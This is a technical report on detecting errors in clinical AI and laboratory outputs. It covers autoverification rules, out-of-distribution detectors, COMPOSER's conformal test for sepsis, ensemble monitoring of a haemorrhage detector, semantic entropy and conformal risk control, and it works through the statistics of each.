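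The pass rate in those three months was 75.2%. Staff examined 381 held specimens and found that 36 had been held only because a limit was too tight. For example, the limit for the hormone T3 was 1.65, but the normal range extended to 1.92. Widening such limits raised the pass rate to 77.8%, and the median time to a result fell from 122 to 89 minutes. In the revised system, plausible limits accounted for 70% of the holds and delta checks for 26%. The ten rules about disagreement between hormones accounted for only 0.4%, but Gao and colleagues consider these patterns clinically important because they can indicate a faulty measurement or an unusual disease.

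Pass rates can differ greatly depending on the unit counted. Çinpolat reports that the software released 71% of individual results but only 21% of whole tubes, because one held result is enough to hold up a tube. If each result had an independent 71% chance of passing, a tube with five tests would pass 18% of the time. A learning system that fills in ten fields of a form would have the same problem, so its coverage should be stated per form as well as per field.

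Zhu and colleagues drew 20,996 chemistry reports at random from 20 Chinese laboratories and had an expert panel judge each one. The panel would have held 1,808. An older set of strict rules missed 203 of these and held 8,997 acceptable reports. A new set, with limits taken mostly from past results, missed 442 and held 4,119 acceptable ones.

The new rules therefore avoided about 20 false flags for every additional report they missed. Overall agreement with the panel rose from 56% to 78%, because acceptable reports outnumber the others by more than ten to one. A laboratory that looked only at overall agreement would not notice that missed reports had more than doubled.

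### Machine learning on blood counts

A trained model can use many values together, while rules apply one limit at a time. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026) compared the two at a hospital in Thailand in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*. They collected 63,201 blood counts from 2024, trained models on 80% of them and tested on the remaining 12,641. The best model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

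The table shows this comparison beside the one by Zhu and colleagues. The shares released for blood counts are calculated from the published error rates.

| Checking system | Released without a flag | Acceptable reports flagged | Faulty reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, strict rules | 50% | 47% | 11% |
| Chemistry, new rules | 74% | 21% | 24% |
| Blood counts, hospital rules | 35% | 54% | 11% |
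| Blood counts, XGBoost set to catch 95% | 58% | 19% | 5% |
| Blood counts, XGBoost set to catch 97.5% | 48% | 31% | 2.5% |

Unlike the new chemistry rules, XGBoost reduced both missed faults and false flags. In the test set, the setting that catches 95% of faulty counts would miss roughly 190 of them, compared with 430 under the hospital rules, and would raise about 1,600 false flags instead of 4,800.

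Part of the model's gain may come from being compared with weak rules. The hospital's rules hold any sample in which red cells make up less than 36% of the blood volume, and the average among acceptable samples was 37%. If those values follow a bell curve, that rule alone would flag about two in five acceptable samples, so a more sensible limit might reduce the model's advantage. The model also has not replaced hand-written rules, since its three most influential inputs were warnings that the analyser had already produced. The researchers left out records with missing data and did not include delta checks, so the results do not show how the model would compare with a complete set of laboratory rules.

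### True results and reviewers' opinions

The reliability of an error rate depends on how the wrong outputs were identified. Zhu and colleagues' panel judged whether a report should go out, but did not establish whether the numbers matched the patient's blood. Holding a report could therefore count as correct even if the alarming change it showed was real, and releasing a report from a mislabelled tube could count as correct if every value looked ordinary.

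The blood-count study had firmer evidence, because it compared many analyser results with hand counts made under a microscope. But 18,703 of its 19,540 faulty samples included a disagreement between the two counts, and hand counts also contain error. The study's limit for neutrophils was 5%. For example, if 60% of a patient's white cells are neutrophils and a technician counts 200 cells, chance alone would put the hand count more than 5% away from the true share about 39% of the time. The study could therefore have labelled a correct analyser result as faulty.

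A checker trained on specialists' opinions learns to reproduce those opinions. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes a 2016 neural network that learned when to release chemistry results from rules agreed by seven specialists. Such a network can apply their judgement consistently, but high agreement with them is no evidence that it finds errors they would overlook. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence that a checker catches errors. Jin and colleagues say their system released over 3.5 million reports without one clinical complaint, but a clinician who receives a wrong but believable result has no reason to complain.

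Tests are stronger when they add new information. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro's laboratory took a second sample whenever staff suspected an error, although this could not reveal errors that nobody suspected. Çinpolat's staff also added interfering substances to samples, so they knew those samples were faulty and could check whether the rules flagged them, but adding faults deliberately cannot show how common each fault is in practice.

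Published error rates also need a clear denominator. The review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a trial in which a learned system passed 88.14% of chemistry reports with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. That rate could mean 0.62% of faulty reports or 0.62% of all reports, which are very different results. In the invented service, the 40 errors missed each day are 20% of wrong outputs but only 0.4% of all outputs. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad ask that future studies report wrongly released and wrongly held results separately.

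### Wrong values that pass every rule

Suppose a patient's HbA1c was 6.3% at the last visit and has risen to 7.2%, which is in the diabetic range. A nurse swaps two labels, so the report shows another person's 6.4%. The HbA1c rules would release that value because it is within the plausible limits, is only 1.6% above the last one, and would agree with an ordinary glucose result. They would have held the correct 7.2% because it is a 14% rise.

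A stuck sensor can hide a change in the same way. If a heart monitor keeps reporting 80 beats a minute while the patient's heart rate climbs to 120, and lactate is 2.0, the invented model's risk stays at 0.31. The correct risk is 0.69, above the alarm level of 0.55. The delta check misses the error because the output has not changed. A rule that flags readings that stay exactly the same for ten minutes would catch this fault, but only if someone had thought to include it.

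Delta checks also need an earlier result from the same patient, and at the Barcelona hospital only 55% of potassium results had one. Statistical tests for unfamiliar cases can examine many values together without an earlier result, and may find odd combinations that no rule describes. They would not help with the swapped HbA1c tube, because it contains an ordinary sample of another person's blood.

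## Detecting unfamiliar cases and unreliable predictions

A statistical score can help find suspect outputs by measuring how much a case differs from the training data or by estimating how likely the prediction is to be wrong. The two kinds of score often flag the same outputs, because models tend to do worse on unfamiliar cases, but not always.

Suppose a sepsis model trained only on adults receives the record of a 15-year-old with a sprained ankle. The patient is unfamiliar, but a low risk score is almost certainly right. Now suppose the training data contain 1,000 adults with nearly the same readings as a new patient, and half of them developed sepsis. The new patient is familiar, but a yes-or-no prediction will be wrong about half the time.

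*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors meant to find unfamiliar cases instead measure whether the model has low confidence or produces atypical internal values. An unfamiliar case may cause neither, so some errors will remain however well a developer tunes the detector.

### Measuring distance from the training data

A *distance score* measures how far a case lies from the training cases. The simplest version counts how many standard deviations each input is from its average, but this ignores how the inputs usually vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for it. For two inputs that are a and b standard deviations from their averages and have a correlation of r, the formula is:

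distance² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the patients in a training set have an average heart rate of 90 with a standard deviation of 15, and an average lactate of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between the two is 0.6.

| Patient | Heart rate | Lactate | Distance² | Share of training patients further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 3.0 | 5 | About 8% |
| B | 120 | 1.0 | 20 | About 1 in 22,000 |

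Every reading in the table is two standard deviations from its average, so separate limits on heart rate and lactate would treat the patients alike. The Mahalanobis distance flags patient B, who has a fast heart rate but unusually low lactate. The last column assumes the readings follow bell curves.

A *density score* estimates how common cases like the new one are in the training data. If the data form a single bell-shaped cloud, density and Mahalanobis distance rank cases in the same order, but they can differ when the data form separate groups. For example, if half the training patients are newborns weighing about 3.5 kg and half are adults weighing about 75 kg, the average weight is about 39 kg. A child of 39 kg is at the average but resembles nobody in the data. A density score would flag the child, and so would the distance to the nearest training patients.

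Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because two pictures of the same organ can differ at almost every pixel. Developers often instead compare *features*, the intermediate values a neural network calculates from an image. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) also describes reconstruction methods, in which software learns to rebuild familiar images. A large error in rebuilding a new image suggests that it is unfamiliar.

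### How well the scores work on medical images

In practice, learning systems do receive entirely the wrong kind of input. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives the example of a system for reading photographs of the retina, which may receive a picture of the outside of the eye or even a chest X-ray. Images of the right organ that come from a different scanner or show an unfamiliar disease are harder to detect.

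*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 sets of medical images. The familiar images were microscope pictures of tumour tissue, video frames from gallbladder surgery and brain scans. The table gives average results for unfamiliar images that were fairly similar to these. *Separation*, which researchers call the AUROC, is the chance that a method scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

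| Method | Separation | Unfamiliar images accepted when 95% of familiar ones are |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance at several layers of the network | 96% | 12% |
| ViM, which combines features with the scores for each possible answer | 81% | 49% |
| Mahalanobis distance at one late layer | 79% | 51% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 72% | 63% |
| The model's confidence in its answer | 53% | 92% |

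Using the model's confidence to detect unfamiliar images was barely better than guessing. In the surgery videos, when the model labelled an instrument as a grasper, a common surgical tool, its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs' kidneys. A rule that flagged low confidence would have flagged more of the familiar images than the unfamiliar ones.

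The 96% at the top of the table probably overstates how well that method would catch an unfamiliar disease, and Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the result may mislead. The method uses early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges, so it easily detects a change of scanner or staining. It did much worse at detecting a different type of cell in tissue images from the same scanner and institution. The team also used examples of unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight, and a hospital may not have such examples for the next fault.

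The features also leave out much of what the model does not need. The methods had difficulty detecting moderate smoke in the surgery videos, which the team attributes to the model having learned to focus on instruments, while the smoke was often elsewhere in the picture. Missing the smoke may be harmless if the instrument is still clear, but it would be a problem if the hospital used the same detector to protect a second model that identifies organs.

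A distance score can therefore be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, tested methods for detecting scans unfamiliar to a model that outlines lung tumours on CT. They used 140 lung-cancer scans as familiar cases and 1,916 other scans as unfamiliar ones. The model marked at least one supposed tumour on almost 90% of the unfamiliar scans.

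Mahalanobis distance was good at detecting scans of the wrong part of the body, but often missed chest scans from patients with the wrong disease. When set to accept 95% of the lung-cancer scans, it accepted only about 3% of the kidney and pancreas scans, but 45% of chest scans from patients with blood clots in the lungs and 59% of those from patients who had tested negative for COVID-19.

Training a detector on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar scans worked better. The detector examined the region around each supposed tumour and failed to flag 15% of the blood-clot scans and 26% of the COVID-negative ones. Those figures rose to 26% and 43% when the training examples excluded the disease being tested. The higher figures better indicate how the detector would handle an unanticipated disease.

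The same difficulty arises with ordinary patient records. Azizmalayeri compared existing methods on tabular medical data and found that they detected obvious departures from the training data but performed poorly on subtle ones.

### COMPOSER's test

COMPOSER, the sepsis model that discounts old measurements, also has a built-in test for unfamiliar cases. The test is a form of *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that compare a new case with a reference set and calculate how many of the reference cases are at least as unusual. Each hour, the software takes these steps:

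1. A small neural network condenses the patient's record into a list of 40 numbers.
2. The software compares this list with two reference sets from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite lists.
3. For each set, it adds up the similarities and reverses the sign. A higher total means a more unusual patient. It scores every reference case in the same way.
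4. The share of reference cases that are at least as unusual as the new patient is the *p-value* for that set.
5. If both p-values are 0.05 or less, the software labels the case *indeterminate* and gives no sepsis score. If either is above 0.05, it passes the case to the part of the model that predicts sepsis.

In this invented example, each reference set has 1,000 cases.

| Patient | Septic cases at least as unusual | p-value | Non-septic cases at least as unusual | p-value | Result |
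|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.030 | 12 | 0.012 | Indeterminate |
| B | 80 | 0.080 | 12 | 0.012 | Sepsis score |
| C | 50 | 0.050 | 50 | 0.050 | Indeterminate |

Patient B gets a score because 8% of the septic reference cases are at least as unusual as B. This does not mean B has sepsis, because the test only determines whether the model should give a score, and that score could still be low.

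Cosine similarity also has a weakness, because it ignores size. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of exactly 1, although every number in the second is twice as large. A patient's condensed record can therefore be extreme and still pass the test if it points in a common direction.

If new patients came from the same population as a reference set, only about 5% of them would have a p-value of 0.05 or less for that set. COMPOSER rejects far more than 5%, even though a case has to fail against both of its reference sets. One likely reason is that Shashikumar and colleagues selected the reference cases partly by how much data was missing and how well the model had predicted the outcome, rather than at random. They kept the selection that scored best on a measure that gave extra weight to catching sepsis. The test therefore measures how closely a patient resembles cases the model handled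 well, which mixes unfamiliarity with the likelihood of error. That may be useful to a hospital, but the 0.05 threshold no longer corresponds to a 5% rejection rate.

### COMPOSER's results

The study used six groups of patients, 515,720 in total, from intensive-care units and emergency departments in two American hospital systems. The table gives the range across the three groups in each setting. A *window* is one hourly prediction.

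| Setting | Indeterminate windows, patients without sepsis | Indeterminate windows, patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

Overall, about 20% of non-septic and 8% of septic windows were indeterminate. The lower rate for septic windows is reassuring because withholding a prediction can delay a warning. In the typical group, 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic windows rejected, so COMPOSER could not have warned about them in time.

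Shashikumar and colleagues compared COMPOSER with a plain two-layer neural network that used the same input variables. They tested both at a hospital system that had supplied no training patients for the final model. In intensive care, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the plain network, a reduction of about 85%. In a 20-bed unit, that would mean fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency departments, COMPOSER produced 78% fewer false alarms.

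The conformal test cannot be credited with the whole reduction in false alarms, because the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's discount for stale measurements and the team trained the two models differently. Withholding predictions also reduces false alarms automatically, since a missing score cannot set off an alarm. Ignoring a random quarter of the non-septic windows would have cut false alarms by roughly a quarter. A fair test would run COMPOSER with and without the conformal step, adjust both versions to catch the same share of septic patients, and compare their false alarms.

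The published figures are also hard to reconcile. In the external intensive-care group, the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, even though false alarms fell sharply. The plain network reportedly raised alarms in 33% of non-septic windows, and only about 3% of all windows were septic. Even if it had caught every septic window, at most about 8% of its alarms could have been correct when counted by window. Alarms were probably counted differently for the two figures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

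Some of the remaining false alarms may have been useful. About half were for patients who, within three days, had another serious problem or risk, such as needing a ventilator or developing sepsis later than the study's 48-hour limit.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how clinicians should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a patient with many missing results might get more blood tests. If the screen stays blank when a prediction is withheld, a nurse could take that as a sign that the patient is at low risk.

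### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

The University of California San Diego later connected COMPOSER to an alert for nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the change with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. The alert fired about 235 times a month, or fewer than two per nurse. In more than half of cases, the nurse answered that they would notify a doctor immediately.

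| Deaths in hospital among septic patients | Rate |
|---|---|
| Before the alert | 10.3% |
| After the alert | 9.5% |
| Statistical estimate for the same period without the alert | 11.4% |

The researchers report a 1.9 percentage point reduction in the death rate (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 more survivors in five months. This figure compares the observed rate of 9.5% with an estimated 11.4%. The observed rate fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance with groups this size. The evidence for a benefit therefore depends on the statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen.

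Such an estimate is reasonable in principle, because the season and the mix of patients can change the death rate. But it is weaker than a comparison with similar patients treated at the same hospital in the same months without the alert. No such group existed, because both departments switched the alert on. The reduction was also statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

The alert could also have changed which patients counted as septic. The definition depends partly on whether doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics, which an alert encourages, so the later group might have included milder cases. However, patients' recorded severity was similar before and after the alert was introduced, which is evidence against a large shift toward milder cases.

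The alert may have helped by making treatment faster and more complete. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with an estimated 48.4% without the alert, and patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would call a doctor. But the study did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. It also evaluated the complete alert together with the staff's response, so it does not show how much the conformal test contributed.

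### Confidence scores and ensembles

To judge whether a prediction is likely to be wrong, a hospital often starts with the model's own *confidence score*. A neural network that chooses between several answers gives each one a raw score. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum so that they add up to 1. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the model's confidence in the first answer is about 94%.

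This result depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, even though they indicate much less support for every answer. The percentages must add up to 100% across the available options, so one option can still get nearly all of it when none is right. Some detectors therefore use the highest raw score instead of the final percentage. On the lung scans, this caught more of the COVID-negative patients but still let through about 40% of the chest scans in both groups.

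An *ensemble* is a group of models that make the same kind of prediction. Developers train them from different starting points, on different data or with different designs, and then compare their answers. If five models each estimate a patient's risk at 50%, all five predictions indicate that the available readings are inconclusive. If the estimates are instead 5%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the models have learned conflicting rules for this patient, which often happens where training examples are scarce.

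An ensemble catches an error only if at least one member gives a different answer. If five models were each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong in about 3 cases out of 10,000. Real models often learn from the same data and fail on the same difficult cases, so the true figure can be far higher.

### Five models checking a sixth

The Ensembled Monitoring Model applies this idea to a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used it to check software that detects bleeding in the skull on CT scans. They trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 scans from a public dataset. Each network was given the same scan as the commercial model and predicted whether the scan showed bleeding. The number of networks that agreed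 with the commercial model determined how much confidence a radiologist should have in its result.

The team tested the system on 2,919 scans, 45% of which contained bleeding. The commercial model was wrong on 592 of them.

| Checking models in agreement | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Four or fewer | 848 | 454 | 35% |
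| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 20% |

The commercial model was wrong about four times as often when at least one checker disagreed with it, so agreement is clearly informative. But all five checkers agreed with it in 138 of its errors. Those cases make up under 5% of the scans, which is the figure that accounts of the study emphasise, and 23% of the errors. The 23% is more informative for someone relying on the checkers to catch mistakes.

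The shared errors also tended to be the more dangerous kind. The published counts imply that the commercial model missed 532 of the 1,315 scans with bleeding and reported bleeding on 60 scans that had none. Of the 138 errors that all five checkers supported, 117 were missed bleeding. In this test set, about 12% of the scans that all six models labeled "no bleeding" did show bleeding. In a hospital where only 5% of scans show bleeding, that figure would be below 1%.

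Five independent checkers would all support 23% of the errors only if each was wrong on about three-quarters of those scans. The checkers were evidently not independent, even though they used different network designs. Fang and colleagues found that the shared errors mostly involved very small bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. They do not know whether the commercial model was trained on the same public dataset, which could also have led it to make the same errors.

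Adding more networks of the same kind may not help much with these scans. On one of the team's two measures, performance rose from one checker to four and then levelled off. A repeat scan a few hours later or a radiologist's examination of the patient would add information not in the original image.

Agreement can also be more reliable for some patients than for others. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, report gaps in performance by sex, age and racial group, which they think probably come from unrepresentative training data. A hospital would need to check whether unanimous agreement is equally reliable for each group it treats.

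### The effect of prevalence

The system flagged a report of bleeding if no more than two of the five checkers agreed with the commercial model, but it flagged a report of no bleeding only if all five disagreed. The researchers then resampled the scans to imitate settings where 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have bleeding, and assumed that a radiologist would correct every flagged error.

| Share of patients with bleeding | Relative gain in accuracy, "bleeding" results | False alarms | Relative gain in accuracy, "no bleeding" results | False alarms |
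|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

These figures come from the version the team posted in May 2025. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study that October, and accounts of the published version give matching main results. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports a maximum gain of 38.57% and false alarms below 1% for "bleeding" results. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* also repeats that the checkers missed the main model's error in 4% of cases.

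The 38% is a relative gain in the share of the model's "bleeding" results that are right. When 5% of patients have bleeding, that share rises from about 46% to about 63%. The figure does not mean that the system corrects 38% of all errors or finds 38% more bleeding.

The gains and the false-alarm rates also appear to have different denominators. The gains are relative to the accuracy of one type of result, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans, because they change with prevalence as such shares would. If so, the published rates correspond to roughly these counts per 10,000 scans.

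| Share of patients with bleeding | "Bleeding" results corrected | Unneeded reviews | "No bleeding" results corrected | Unneeded reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 90 | 230 | 110 |
| 15% | 100 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 115 | 15 | 35 | 140 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that flags on "no bleeding" results are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence, because at lower prevalence the burden of false alarms outweighs the gain. But the counts imply that at 5% prevalence, radiologists would do about four unneeded reviews for each missed bleed they found. A hospital might well accept that, since a review may take minutes and untreated bleeding can kill.

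The larger limitation is that the flags catch only about one in five of the bleeds the commercial model misses, judging by the counts in all three settings. Requiring all five checkers to disagree with the model reduces false flags but lets through many errors that three or four checkers would have caught.

Hospitals also need to measure their own prevalence before they use these results. The preprint describes 30%, 15% and 5% as close to the rates in emergency, inpatient and outpatient settings. But in its count of 8,935 scans at the team's institution, prevalence was 6.5% for emergency patients, 34.8% for inpatients and 9.1% for outpatients. By that count, an emergency department should expect results closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

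### Disagreement among generated answers

Checking agreement is harder when a model writes its answers in ordinary language, because a useful score has to compare what the answers mean. "The patient received 2 g of cefazolin" and "cefazolin, two grams" state the same fact in different words, while "0.5 mg" and "5 mg" look similar but differ tenfold.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning. The software asks a language model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model chooses its words. It then groups the answers, usually with the help of another language model, and puts two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and the score is:

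semantic entropy = −sum of (p × ln p)

Suppose that a hospital asks a model ten times which antibiotic a patient received before surgery.

| Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten say cefazolin, in different words | 0 |
| Nine say cefazolin and one says vancomycin | 0.33 |
| Five say cefazolin, three say vancomycin and two say none | 1.03 |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 |

The score can detect invented details because a model without evidence for an answer may invent a different one each time. Asadi and colleagues got varied replies about a nonexistent medical image. Those replies would produce a high score, although a single reply naming melanoma could look plausible.

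A low score is weaker evidence when it is based on few answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all produce it, giving a score of 0. The method also needs some randomness, because if the software always selects the most likely next word, the model will usually repeat itself exactly and the score will be 0 whether the answer is right or wrong.

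The grouping step can fail too. If it treats "0.5 mg" and "5 mg" as the same answer, it hides a dangerous disagreement. If it separates answers that differ only in how much detail they give, it raises a false alarm. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and comparing them adds more.

Answers can also disagree because a question has several correct answers. When prompted for a possible cause of chest pain, a model could output "heart attack" one time and "pneumonia" the next, and both would be reasonable. Semantic entropy is therefore easier to interpret for a question with one correct answer, such as what dose a nurse gave at noon.

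The method cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. If a doctor copied an old penicillin allergy into the notes after tests had ruled it out, all ten answers may report the allergy, giving a semantic entropy of 0. A second language model reading the same notes would probably agree. The allergy-test report could reveal the mistake, but only if the software or a reviewer checks it.

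## Choosing when to raise a flag

A distance, a confidence score or a count of disagreeing models only ranks outputs from least to most suspect. An operator still has to decide how suspect an output must be to raise a flag, and can start from any of four things.

| Starting point | What the operator decides | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The price of an error and of a review | A calibrated chance of error for each output |
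| A limit on released errors | The highest acceptable rate of missed errors | Past outputs with known answers, from similar conditions |
| Review capacity | The number of reviews per day | A score that ranks outputs well |
| A comparison with the reviewer | The price of an error and of a review | Reviewers' answers on many past cases |

### Weighing an error against a review

Suppose a wrong release costs a hospital £1,000 on average (L) and a review costs £20 (c). The reviewer misses a share e of the errors and spoils a share f of the right outputs by changing them to wrong ones. For an output with a chance p of being wrong, the expected costs are:

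release: p × L

review: c + p × e × L + (1 − p) × f × L

Reviewing is cheaper when the first amount is larger than the second. Dividing both by L and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

flag when p > (c/L + f) / (1 − e + f)

Here c/L is 0.02. If the reviewer misses 20% of errors and never spoils a correct output, the trigger is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. If the reviewer also spoils 2% of correct outputs, the trigger is 0.04 / 0.82, or about 4.9%. Even this small rate of spoiling nearly doubles the trigger, because most outputs with a probability of error near the trigger are correct.

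| Chance that the output is wrong | Cost of release | Cost of review, f = 0 | Cost of review, f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £10 | £22 | £42 |
| 3% | £30 | £26 | £45 |
| 10% | £100 | £40 | £58 |

With a perfect reviewer, the rule becomes p > c/L, which is Chow's rule for a fixed cost of rejection. The cost of review should include any harm from waiting. If the delay costs another £30 on average, the 4.9% trigger rises to about 8.5%.

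One value of L is not enough when a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) sets a penalty of 10 for a missed positive case and 1 for a false alarm. If the reviewer is always right and each review carries a penalty of 0.5, the system should answer "no" when the chance of disease is below 5%, answer "yes" when it is above 50%, and send everything in between to review. If the review penalty were above about 0.91, no case would be worth reviewing.

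### Why the chance of error must be calibrated

The cost rule compares p, the stated chance of error, with a trigger calculated from costs, so p has to match how often such outputs are actually wrong. If a model gives some outputs a 2% chance of error but 10% of them are wrong, the hospital releases them at an expected cost of £100 each, when review would have cost £58. A score can have this fault even if it ranks every output correctly, because halving all the stated chances of error leaves the order unchanged but moves some outputs below the trigger.

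A developer can correct the scores by comparing them with past results. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data. Either correction has to be accurate near the trigger, where errors are rare. Among 100 outputs with a true error rate of 3%, chance will produce six or more errors about one time in twelve. A sample of 100 therefore cannot reliably distinguish a 3% error rate from a 6% one, even though they fall on opposite sides of the 4.9% trigger.

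Sometimes even the ranking of outputs by confidence is wrong. For example, a system might produce 1,000 outputs with confidence above 90%. The 800 between 90% and 99% are right 97% of the time, but the 200 above 99% are right only 90% of the time, because mistyped blood test results caused some of the extreme scores. Raising the required confidence from 90% to 99% would cut the number of outputs released by four-fifths and lower their accuracy from 95.6% to 90%.

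*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that making the trigger stricter never lowers accuracy among released outputs if and only if the outputs in each band of scores are no more accurate than all the higher-scoring outputs taken together. An operator can check this condition on past outputs that were not used to build the score.

Doku also found that whether the condition holds depends on why the model is uncertain. When the problem was missing data, abstaining on low-confidence cases improved accuracy almost steadily in film recommendation, online shopping and clinical triage. When the problem was change over time, a confidence score based on the number of past observations did no better than abstaining at random. In that test, which used film ratings, the condition failed three times with this score and once or twice with scores based on model disagreement or on how recent the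 data were. These counts are too small to rank the alternatives. However, counting observations would cause the same problem in a hospital, where a patient can have a long record that mostly predates a new treatment. The count would then suggest more certainty than the record supports.

### How prevalence moves the trigger

When software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, its results depend heavily on how many of the people screened have the disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software with CE Mark for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, the World Health Organization requires such software to detect at least 90% of people with tuberculosis and to clear at least 70% of people without it. The table applies those minimums to 10,000 people.

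| Share of people with tuberculosis | Correct referrals | Unneeded referrals | Share of referrals with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 2,700 | 25% |
| 2% | 180 | 2,940 | 5.8% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 2,985 | 1.5% |

The same arithmetic applies to flags, with wrong outputs in place of people with the disease. Prevalence also affects which outputs are likely to be wrong, so the Ensembled Monitoring Model's flags on "bleeding" results became more useful as bleeding became rarer.

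When prevalence changes, a trigger based on costs stays at the same true chance of error, but the score that corresponds to that chance changes. Suppose a clinic calibrates its software where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, then uses it where 1% do. If the disease looks the same on X-rays in both places, each patient's odds of having it are one-eleventh of what the software calculates, so a score of 10% means a risk of about 1%. To keep flagging "no tuberculosis" results at a true risk of 4.9%, the clinic would have to raise the trigger to a score of about 36%. With the old trigger, it would review results with a true risk as low as 0.5%.

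Moving software from a low-prevalence setting to a high-prevalence one is more dangerous than the reverse. Software calibrated at 1% prevalence and moved to a clinic with 10% would give a score of 1% to patients whose true risk is about 10%, and the clinic would release those results as safe.

### Setting a limit on released errors

A hospital that cannot put a price on a wrong release may still be able to set a limit, such as missed errors in no more than 1% of all outputs. *Conformal risk control*, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, finds a trigger that meets such a limit on average. Applied to flags, it works like this:

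1. The hospital collects n past outputs with known right answers that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each possible trigger, software counts the errors that the system would have released.
3. It adds one to the count, as if the next output were also a missed error, and divides by n + 1.
4. It chooses the loosest trigger for which the result is within the limit.

With 999 past outputs and a limit of 1%, the trigger can miss at most nine errors, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 is exactly 1%. With 99 past outputs, it can't miss any. With fewer than 99, no trigger passes the test, and the system has to flag everything.

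The guarantee covers an average over many possible sets of past cases and next cases, so any one hospital's trigger may not stay within the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in pictures of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that the software missed. They split the pictures at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 to choose the setting and 781 to test it. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the individual tests were above 10%, though some of that spread comes from the small test sets. A hospital that wants to be confident about its own trigger therefore needs a stricter limit or a separate test.

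The method also assumes that past and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift or a new scanner breaks this assumption, and so does choosing past cases from those that reviewers checked, because reviewers mostly see flagged outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the same requirement in its textbook version of the theorem, and a refinement, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026), still relies on it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach to data that are not exchangeable.

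The 2022 method also requires that a stricter trigger never increase the measured loss. Missed errors as a share of all outputs meet this condition, but the error rate among released outputs does not. For example, if two of 100 released outputs are wrong and a stricter trigger flags ten of the correct ones, leaving 90, the error rate among released outputs rises from 2% to 2.2%.

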